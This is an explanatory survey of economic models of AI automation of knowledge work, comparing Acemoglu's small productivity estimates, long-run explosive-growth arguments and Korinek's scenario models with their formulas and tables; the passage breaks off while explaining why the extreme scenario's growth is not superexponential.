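# Superexponential growth assumptions in economic models of AI automation of knowledge work

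## How economists model automation, and what superexponential growth means

Economists' estimates of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy differ by orders of magnitude. Daron Acemoglu of MIT projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has published scenarios in which output grows by as much as 18 percent in a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares the two. Both economists use the same family of models, in which machines take over tasks from people.

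Economists use different inputs in their models of automation, including how quickly tasks pass to machines. Tasks may pass quickly at first and then more slowly as the easy ones run out, they may pass at a steady percentage rate, or the rate itself may keep rising. The last case is superexponential growth, which economists often call explosive. Most of the argument concerns knowledge work, which people do mainly by thinking, as in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

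### Output as a bundle of tasks

In a task-based model, the economy's output comes from many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) contains a current version. A task in this model is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and firms assign all of it to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. Capital includes machines, buildings and software, including AI. If a lawyer costs $90 an hour and reviews three contracts an hour, each review costs $30, and firms switch to software once it can do a review of the same quality for less.

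A task can pass from workers to machines without any technical progress. Wages rise as an economy grows, and Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that a machine too expensive for a job today will pay for itself once the wage has risen far enough, provided someone can build it.

The harder part is how the tasks add up. The standard formula is

Y = (ω₁·x₁^ρ + ω₂·x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

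where Y is output, each x is the amount of one task relative to its starting amount, and each ω is that task's share of spending at the start. A great deal turns on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

A hypothetical office divides its spending equally between two tasks, drafting and checking. If AI makes drafts a hundred times as plentiful while the amount of checking stays the same, output rises thirtyfold when σ is 2, tenfold when σ is 1, and slightly less than twofold when σ is 0.5. At 0.5, even an unlimited supply of drafts could not more than double output, because an unchecked draft is worth little. Economists call a task like checking a weak link. If moving the drafters to checking doubled the amount of checking, the cap on output would rise to four times the original level.

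Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, while noting that estimates range from below one to above it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a theoretical reason to prefer a value below one. If σ is above one, their model of research produces explosive growth from the ordinary accumulation of machines, even without automation, and no such explosion has occurred in the past two centuries.

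They also modelled steady automation, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks people still do each year. Workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour, and output grows at a constant rate. With σ at 0.5 and capital plentiful, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year yields growth of about 2 percent a year, roughly the rate at which income per head has grown in the leading economies. In the long run of their simulation, machines do nearly everything, but labour still earns about two thirds of all income.

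Steady 2 percent growth is therefore compatible with a great deal of automation. For growth to accelerate in the model, the list of human tasks has to shrink faster than it does under steady growth, or run out. Trammell and Korinek explain that if it runs out, machines can build more machines without human labor, and output grows exponentially even with unchanging technology, probably much faster than today. If each generation of machines is also more productive than the last, the growth rate itself rises.

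### Three shapes of growth

One equation covers both steady and accelerating growth:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

The left side is how much x gains per year. Dividing by x gives the growth rate, a·x^b. When b is zero, the growth rate is constant at a, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time, about 35 years at 2 percent. When b is above zero, the growth rate rises with x, so growth is superexponential and each doubling takes less time than the last.

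Solving the equation shows how abruptly such a path ends. The quantity x^(−b) falls in a straight line, losing a·b every year, and when it hits zero x is infinite. From a starting value x₀ this happens at

t* = 1/(a·b·x₀^b)

If b = 1, x₀ = 1 and the starting growth rate is 2 percent, then 1/x begins at 1 and falls by 0.02 a year. It reaches 1/2 in year 25, when x has doubled, and 1/4 in year 37.5, so the second doubling takes only 12.5 years. In year 50 it reaches zero and the formula breaks down, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

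The time remaining until the singularity is always one divided by the product of b and the current growth rate, so the date is sensitive to b. At 2 percent growth, the singularity is 91 years away if b is 0.55 and 500 years away if b is 0.1.

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling c, following dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/c). Economists use it for quantities with a natural maximum. Korinek and colleagues use one logistic curve for the share of tasks that AI affects and another for how widely people use AI on those tasks.

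All three paths in the table start at 1, with initial growth of 2 percent a year. The logistic path has a ceiling of 4, and the superexponential one has b = 1.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.57 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 37.5 | 1.90 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 49 | 2.21 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 100 | 3.31 | 7.39 | no value |

After ten years the paths differ by a few percent, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. By year 49, one path is about twenty times as high as the others.

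Superexponential growth does not have to reach infinity at a finite date, though. If the growth rate starts at 2 percent and doubles every 25 years, it reaches 32 percent after a century and keeps rising forever, but x is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, and they call growth with a singularity Type II. A forecaster who expects growth to keep accelerating may well mean Type I.

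No real quantity becomes infinite, so a formula that predicts a singularity must fail before the predicted date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to two thousand years of world population and arrived at a "doomsday" of Friday 13 November 2026 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). That day has now passed, but the formula had failed long before it. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of the same work).

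### Capability, reach, use and output

A claim about superexponential growth may refer to AI's capability, the share of tasks AI can do, the share it actually does, or the economy's output. Most disputes arise because people switch between these quantities without saying so.

AI capability has no natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures it by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first estimate how long an expert needs for each test task, then fit a curve that relates task length to the AI's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR (2026) increased the number of test tasks from 170 to 228. The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities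 Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one number.

The scale affects the shape of the curve. The logarithm of a series that doubles every year is a straight line, so the same progress can look exponential when measured in hours and linear when measured in points.

Shares behave differently because they cannot pass 100 percent. The share of tasks that AI can do may grow at an accelerating rate for some years, but then it has to level off. The share also depends on what work the economy contains. If an AI's time horizon goes from eight hours to sixteen, it can do no more of a job made up of ten-minute tasks it could already do.

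Korinek and colleagues give a worked example of the remaining steps, for the start of 2030 in the middle one of their three scenarios. AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks. People use it in 40 percent of the cases where one of those tasks comes up, so AI has a hand in 12 percent of all task instances. On each of these it lowers the cost by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 percent. The tasks that people did before AI account for 60 percent of spending, so the gain is

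0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percent. This is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour or more capital does not explain. In the same model TFP grows by 1 percent a year without any AI, so a technology that reaches nearly a third of all tasks has added about three years' worth of ordinary progress.

Experts seem to disagree mainly about how AI capability translates into economic output. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that differing beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy accounted for more of the disagreement among experts' forecasts than differing beliefs about how fast AI would progress. Two economists who expect the same growth in capability, superexponential or not, can therefore forecast very different paths for output.

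### From the intelligence explosion to the long-run growth record

The idea of explosive growth through AI began as a claim about capability. Good (1962), a British statistician, reasoned that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could, at many times the expense, build one with that of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" to follow. In 1965 he called this the intelligence explosion, the name still used today. He also predicted, according to the quotation site organism.earth, that such a machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, but none was.

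Good offered no equation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later treated the passage as a question about how fast intelligence grows when it is used to produce better intelligence. Aghion and colleagues modeled the growth of ideas, once machines do all the research, as dA/dt = A^(1+φ). This is the equation above with a set to 1 and φ in place of b. If φ is positive, the model reaches a singularity at time 1/(φ·A₀^φ). If each advance makes the next one harder to find, so that φ is zero or less, no explosion follows. They also showed that intelligence could explode without output doing the same, since much production also needs physical tasks.

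Davidson (2021) makes the fullest argument about output itself in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, where he considers whether world output might grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. He starts from historical data, in which growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred.

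The usual explanation is a feedback loop. Better ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a farmer who copies a plough design takes nothing from its inventor. Doubling the people and the ploughs is therefore enough to double output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it, which pushes b above zero.

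Roodman added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to data on world output since 10,000 BCE. He estimates b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. The fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, but this assumes the equation is right. Roodman takes the result as a hint about the direction of output. He thinks it might still rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or the system might collapse.

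His own checks cast doubt on the equation. When he fitted it only to earlier data and simulated forward, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded at least 90 percent of the simulated paths, while output since 1990 has been low relative to the simulations. The nineteenth century looks like a break from earlier growth. Davidson reports that most papers on very long-run growth describe a one-off jump around the industrial revolution, and the ancient figures are too rough to rule that out.

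Some evidence supports the loop. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had long been isolated from each other and found that their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. But five regions is a small sample, and Davidson acknowledges that some simply had better plants and animals to domesticate.

The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, so more output no longer led to more people. Since about 1900, income per head in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2 percent a year. Davidson proposes that AI could restore the loop: output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce the ideas that more people used to produce. The historical record supports this only if AI can replace people very widely, in research as well as in production,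 and he judges explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Economists in a survey he cites expected growth in income per head to average about 2.1 percent a year up to 2100, and each gave at least a 90 percent probability that the average would be below 5 percent. However, nobody had shown them the long-run data or raised the possibility of advanced AI.

Steady growth is a less natural default than those answers suggest. Trammell and Korinek call it a recent anomaly in the longer historical record, and most theories that try to explain growth from within the model produce it only if b is exactly zero. If b differs even slightly from zero, the growth rate either rises towards infinity or falls towards zero. Davidson's preferred explanation for steady growth in the twentieth century is that a growing number of researchers made up for ideas becoming harder to find. Population growth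 is now slowing, so the same explanation implies slower growth this century unless something other than people does the research.

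## The case for gradual automation

Economists who expect gradual automation mostly count the tasks that AI is likely to take over in the next ten years, estimate the saving on each, and add up the savings, rather than arguing from the long-run growth record. The best-known example is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which he circulated as a working paper in 2024.

### Hulten's theorem

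Acemoglu's method rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Suppose a task accounts for a share s of all spending, and its cost falls by a small fraction π. If firms went on working exactly as before, the cost of producing the same output would fall by s·π. In practice they will use more of the cheaper task and less of the others. But they had already chosen the cheapest mix at the old prices, so a small move away from it saves almost nothing extra. Adding up over all tasks gives

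TFP gain ≈ s₁·π₁ + s₂·π₂ + … = share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

The theorem assumes competitive markets, where spending on a task reflects what the task adds to output.

In the earlier example of an office that divides its spending equally between drafting and checking, the theorem implies that total costs fall by 5 percent if drafting becomes 10 percent cheaper. The exact figure is 5.1 percent if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, and 5.3 percent if σ is 2. σ hardly matters for a change this small, but it matters a lot for large ones. If drafting became a hundred times cheaper, total costs would fall by 70 percent with σ at 0.5 and by 98 percent with σ at 2. Acemoglu can leave σ out only because he expects the savings to be small.

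### From tasks to 0.66 percent

Acemoglu assumes that tasks AI could do much faster, which economists call exposed, make up about 20 percent of GDP, a figure based on a 2023 study of language models by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. He then assumes that firms will find AI profitable for 23 percent of the exposed tasks. That number comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, which found that American firms would profit from adopting it in 23 percent of the relevant tasks at current costs. He multiplies the two shares to estimate that AI will affect 4.6 percent of the economy within ten years.

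For the saving on each task he averages two studies. One found that ChatGPT raised the productivity of professionals on writing tasks by 40 percent, and the other that an AI assistant raised that of customer service workers by 14 percent. The average is 27 percent, which he treats as a saving on labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on the full cost is about 14 percent. The whole calculation is

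0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over ten years, less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The often-quoted 0.71 percent comes from the same calculation with a labour share of 57 percent.

Acemoglu thinks even this is too high. Both studies looked at work that is easy for AI to learn because people can easily tell a good result from a bad one. Much other work, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, depends on context and has no clear measure of success. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers his estimate to a little over half a percent.

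### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the formula and got a ten-year gain of 6.8 percent, ten times Acemoglu's. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the two sets of inputs side by side. The last column of the table below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and changes one input at a time.

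| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 1.99% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.44% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 0.98% |
| Labour share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.71% |

Exposure accounts for 47 percent of the gap, profitability for 33 percent, the saving per task for 17 percent and the labour share for the rest. These shares are calculated in logarithms because the inputs are multiplied together.

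The 60 percent is also the weakest of Aghion and Bunel's numbers. It comes from a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require, while two studies that rated individual tasks found 18.5 and 19.9 percent. Aghion and Bunel also treat this share of tasks as a share of GDP, which assumes that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. They acknowledge that their estimate depends heavily on such choices, and the gain runs from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year across the inputs they consider reasonable.

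They have a better case on profitability, the part of the calculation that depends on the speed of progress. Svanberg and colleagues' profitable share of 23 percent is based on prices at the time, so keeping it fixed for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper to use. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, in which case Svanberg and colleagues' projections put the profitable share at about 50 percent within the decade. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent, and Acemoglu's estimate would rise to 2.3 percent with nothing else changed. All these shares come from computer vision, and language models may differ.

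To estimate the saving per task, Aghion and Bunel include an experiment in which programmers became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu left it out because it tested one narrowly defined task. They also use the customer service workers' productivity gain after several months, about 25 percent, whereas Acemoglu used the gain in the first month.

### Newer inputs

All of these numbers describe AI from 2023 or earlier, and it has become far more capable since. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post on the same framework, reports that Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on records of how people use the company's AI model Claude, implies 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. That may be too high for the economy as a whole, because people bring Claude the tasks it is good at. MIT Stone Center also uses the inputs from Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios and gets 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent over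 six years. Even the lowest of these matches Acemoglu's ten-year gain.

Other forecasters' estimates are closer to his. According to a table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to add 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055. The second 1.5 points would take twenty years, so the gains would come more slowly after 2035.

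Acemoglu has not raised his estimate, which Lichtenberg (2026) still gives as roughly 0.55 percent over a decade in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. In his essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026, translated by the Chinese site Huxiu), Acemoglu expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work completely in the next ten years. That is close to the 4.6 percent he originally calculated, although the ten years now begin two years later. Aghion and Bunel also repeat their figures unchanged in a later newspaper article, *Ignore the doomsayers*.

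Acemoglu's exposure figure looks the most dated, since it reflects what people in 2023 thought language models could do. But raising it alone does not change his conclusion much. With the 50 percent exposure that Korinek and colleagues use in their most extreme scenario, his estimate of the ten-year gain would be 1.7 percent.

### What the method assumes about speed

Acemoglu's formula gives the total gain over ten years but not the path within them. AI takes over a fixed set of tasks and makes each cheaper once, after which there is no further gain. This is the only one of the three shapes of growth that levels off. Aghion and Bunel state explicitly that the boost to growth is temporary and ends when the whole economy has adopted AI.

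Better AI can raise the formula's result only by raising its inputs, and two of the inputs are shares that cannot exceed 100 percent. If every task in the economy were exposed and AI were profitable on all of them, Acemoglu's saving per task would imply a gain of about 14 percent over ten years, or 1.4 percent a year. Growth could become explosive only if the saving per task kept rising or if AI improved the research that produces better AI, and the calculation includes neither.

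Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, but they acknowledge the omission. They think AI that helps produce ideas could permanently raise the growth rate, by an amount they find hard to estimate. Their figure of 0.68 percentage points a year may therefore be a lower bound, although they warn that a few dominant technology companies could slow growth by keeping competitors out.

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent is not evidence against superexponential growth, because his method excludes the feedback that would produce it. The case for gradual automation depends on whether there are good reasons to exclude that feedback, at least for the next decade.

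### Why adoption may take decades

Electricity is the standard example. Early factories, like water mills, ran all their machines from one long rotating shaft and had to line the machines up along it. Replacing the water wheel with an electric motor left this layout in place and saved little. The gains came from the 1910s on, when each machine could have its own small motor, and owners could rearrange the floor and build assembly lines. The process took about thirty years.

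Aghion and Bunel use the same history to argue that the gains from AI are near. Machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, so a thirty-year lag would be ending about now. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matched the electricity wave in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched the American computer and internet boom of 1996 to 2007. In both cases growth later fell below its rate before the wave, dropping from 3.1 to 1.4 percent a year in the 1930s and from 2.2 to 1.0 percent after 2007. The Depression and the financial crisis contributed to these declines, but neither wave led to a lasting acceleration in growth.

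In his 2026 essay, Acemoglu uses the example of speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997, but consumers got little from the technology for the next twenty years because of company takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. He expects similar "last mile" problems with AI, because automating a whole job requires AI to be more reliable than it is now and many organisations to change how they work.

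These precedents are limited because AI might do some of the reorganising itself, whereas an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. We cannot infer from the history of electricity how much that would shorten the delay.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument from slow adoption into a general account of AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they regard as transformative. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing new AI methods, building products, getting people and firms to use them, and changing organisations, habits and laws to make that use worthwhile, which is slower.

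Safety is one limit on how fast work can be automated. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of the inputs it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Failures like this are hard to foresee, so hospitals and regulators move slowly. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of practice because each step onto real roads had to be safe. By contrast, the game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself for a few hours.

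Other limits apply to ordinary office work. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI has to learn it on the job, often separately in each firm. Tests of AI also tend to cover work that is easy to grade. A high score on the bar exam is weak evidence that an AI can prepare a legal filing, where lawyers can reasonably disagree about strategy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having access to AI and relying on it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered its more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Adoption has grown quickly since these figures were collected, though Federal Reserve economists Carollo,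 Crane and colleagues still find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Unlike Acemoglu's argument, this one does not require AI progress to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades even if capability improves very fast, because the delays lie outside the technology. Superexponential growth in capability would therefore not refute them, but they would be wrong if highly capable AI spread through firms quickly or made it unnecessary to reorganise them.

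The main challenge is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this leads to superintelligence within a few years, predicts that progress will speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by both sides, Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect gradual growth from year to year. They argue in their guide that better technical design cannot remove non-technical obstacles. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

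They have since given that possibility more weight. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs, but denies that any laboratory result could suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a new research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

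## Scenario models that take the speed of automation as given

Some economists think nobody can know yet how fast AI will take over tasks, so they treat the speed as an input and work out what each possible speed would do to output, wages and jobs. Korinek has built two models of this kind, with different co-authors. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, he writes that both the AI leaders who expect transformative AI within years and the critics who find recent advances overhyped acknowledge "profound uncertainty". He thinks economists should analyse the consequences anyway, because they could be so large.

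### Tasks ranked by complexity

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform every task people can. The paper breaks work down into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs for each. New jobs do not lengthen the list, because they only combine the same tasks in new ways. For example, a prompt engineer decides on a goal, drafts a text, reads the result and considers whether to try again, all of which people did long before generative AI.

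At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain threshold of complexity I, and only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold rises exponentially:

I = I₀·e^(gt)

Korinek and Suh base this on the growth of computing power. Chip performance had doubled about every two years for sixty years, and in the decade before they wrote, the computation behind leading AI systems had doubled about every six months.

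How quickly people lose tasks then depends on how complex their tasks are. Complexity may have no upper limit, with tasks becoming rarer as it increases. With a suitable distribution, the threshold passes a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Aghion and colleagues found this steady automation compatible with 2 percent growth. Alternatively, human tasks may have a maximum complexity because the brain has finite computing capacity. In that case, the threshold passes the last task on a definite date T.

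In Korinek and Suh's simulations of the second case, the share of tasks left to people falls in a straight line, from 39 percent at the start to zero at T. After t years, machines are taking over the remaining tasks at a rate of 1/(T − t) a year. If T is 20 years, that is 5 percent a year at first, 10 percent after ten years and 50 percent after eighteen. This rate rises without limit as t approaches T, even though computing power grows at a constant rate. A forecaster can therefore project accelerating automation without assuming that the technology accelerates.

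### The race between automation and investment

Automation spreads the existing machines over more tasks and crowds workers into fewer. As long as each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour, labour is scarcer and earns a premium. The premium disappears once machines can do a share K/(K + L) of all tasks, where K and L are capital and labour in comparable units. From then on, a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work.

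Wages can fall suddenly. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2, wages rise until machines do about 83 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before machines do 91 percent.

New investment postpones this point, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the parameter values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, their long-run formula implies that wages grow by 2 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and by 18 percent if machines take over 9 percent. At 15 percent, wages grow by only 6 percent, because investment no longer keeps up. Above 18 percent, wages collapse and stay flat. These values are illustrative, but faster automation raises wage growth only up to a point. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, the share of remaining tasks automated each year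 eventually exceeds any such threshold, so wages collapse before the last task is automated, however much people save.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. With steady automation, wages roughly keep pace with output. In two others, AGI arrives after 20 years or after 5, the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Output growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year, but wages collapse, after only about three years in the faster case. In the fourth, AI automates many tasks in a short burst but leaves a long tail of tasks that machines cannot do. Wages also collapse in this case, then start to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up. Some tasks may also stay unautomated because society wants people to do them, as might happen with the work of judges and priests.

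Even growth of 18 percent a year is exponential, since it stays constant once machines do everything. Korinek and Suh get superexponential growth only when they let machines do research as well. Technology A then improves according to

dA/dt = A^θ·K^Γ·L^(1−Γ)

where Γ is the automated share of research tasks, K and L are now the capital and labour in research, and θ measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery. Growth becomes superexponential and heads for a singularity once

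Γ / ((1 − Φ)·(1 − θ)) > 1

where Φ is the automated share of tasks in ordinary production. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have estimated how quickly ideas become harder to find, and their figure corresponds to a value of 3.1 for 1 − θ. In that case, if machines do all research, they must also do more than 68 percent of production. If they do half of research, they must do more than 84 percent of production. For this result, Korinek and Suh set σ at 1, which makes weak links less severe than in their other simulations, and they leave out scarce raw materials. They expect such fixed resources to hold back growth eventually.

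### Three inputs that multiply

Nobody has measured the complexity of human tasks in this sense, so in the September 2026 model Korinek and colleagues switch to inputs that researchers can at least partly measure. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change.

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the model. Korinek joined the company's economic advisory council, according to the Richmond Fed, and now works for Anthropic as an economist. The company has a commercial interest in how people see AI's prospects, and some of the model's inputs come from Anthropic's data on Claude use. But the equations and inputs are public, so others can rerun the model with different numbers.

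The share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, m, is an estimated 14 percent in mid-2026, based on how much of each occupation's working time goes to tasks for which people already use Claude. The model leaves out robots, so m cannot exceed 62.4 percent, the share of American workers in knowledge jobs.

Diffusion, d, is how often people use AI on those tasks. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, but most of those firms used it for few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues start d at 10 percent. The gain per task, a, starts between 0.30 and 0.45 in logarithms, or 35 to 57 percent, a range based on field trials and leading firms.

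Both m and d follow logistic paths. For m the formula is

m = 0.624 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

where κ sets how steep the curve is and t₀ is its midpoint. Korinek and colleagues choose a value for 2030 in each scenario, then fit the curve so that it runs from the mid-2026 figure to that value. The path of d has the same form with a ceiling of 100 percent, and a rises in a straight line or stays flat.

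| Assumption for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task, in logarithms (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Product m·d·a | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| Share of AI's work that it does outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

None of the first three inputs differs by more than a factor of three between the modest and extreme scenarios. But the differences multiply:

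2.5 × 3 × 2.67 ≈ 20

Two economists who disagree only moderately about each input can therefore reach results that differ twentyfold. The TFP gains differ by nearly as much, from 0.7 percent in the modest scenario to 13.4 percent in the extreme one.

The product can also be used to test the argument that slow adoption will keep the effects small. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the institute, expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread "more slowly" than most people assume. Combining the extreme scenario's m and a with the modest scenario's d gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is a third of the extreme scenario's product but about one and a half times the substantial scenario's. Slow diffusion therefore does not guarantee a small effect if AI can do enough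 tasks and the gain on each is large.

### Output, wages and unemployment in 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, relative to no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
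| Other workers' wages, relative to no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by much more than TFP. Automated work needs capital, so the return on capital rises and investors supply more of it, until the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. This makes the forecast sensitive to how readily investors respond. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. If it grew by only 1 percent, GDP would be 21 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's return, GDP would be 43 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage would be 30 percent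 higher.

The share of AI's work that it does alone, rather than by helping a worker, matters mainly for who gets the gains. When AI helps a worker, the worker still receives the payment for the task. When AI does the task alone, the whole payment goes to the owners of capital, even if the cost saving is tiny. About half of the conversations in Claude's chat application already look like delegation, as does about three quarters of the use through Anthropic's API. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90 percent of its work alone and creates no new tasks for people. Total labour income is then almost exactly what it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher.

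Unemployment depends on how easily people can change occupation. Korinek and colleagues estimate from American labour data that an unemployed person's search for work is normally 17 percent as effective outside their own group of occupations as within it. They lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, partly because many people would be looking for new kinds of work at the same time. The two lower figures are guesses, since AI has not yet displaced enough workers for anyone to measure the effect.

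The split between lost pay and lost jobs is also uncertain. In the extreme scenario, if knowledge workers' wages adjusted immediately, they would be 42 percent below the no-AI path, but only 2.6 percent of these workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, unemployment among them would reach 24 percent. GDP varies much less, from 29 to 37 percent above the no-AI path.

Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's capability, diffusion and productivity gains are rising, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. GDP would be a slow indicator, because almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. In mid-2027 the formulas put TFP about 0.3 percent above the no-AI path in the modest scenario and 1.3 percent above it in the extreme one, a gap that other economic shocks could easily hide. The inputs diverge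 sooner, with d at 12 percent in the modest scenario and 19 percent in the extreme one by the same date, and m at 16 and 24 percent.

### Why growth cannot become superexponential in this model

None of the inputs in the extreme scenario follows a superexponential path, even though GDP growth rises from about 2 percent to 15.4 percent within four years. The annual growth rate of m falls from about 58 percent in mid-2026 to 15 percent at the start of 2030, and that of d falls from 67 to 30 percent. Because a is a logarithm that rises linearly, productivity on the tasks AI does grows at a constant rate of about 10 percent a year.

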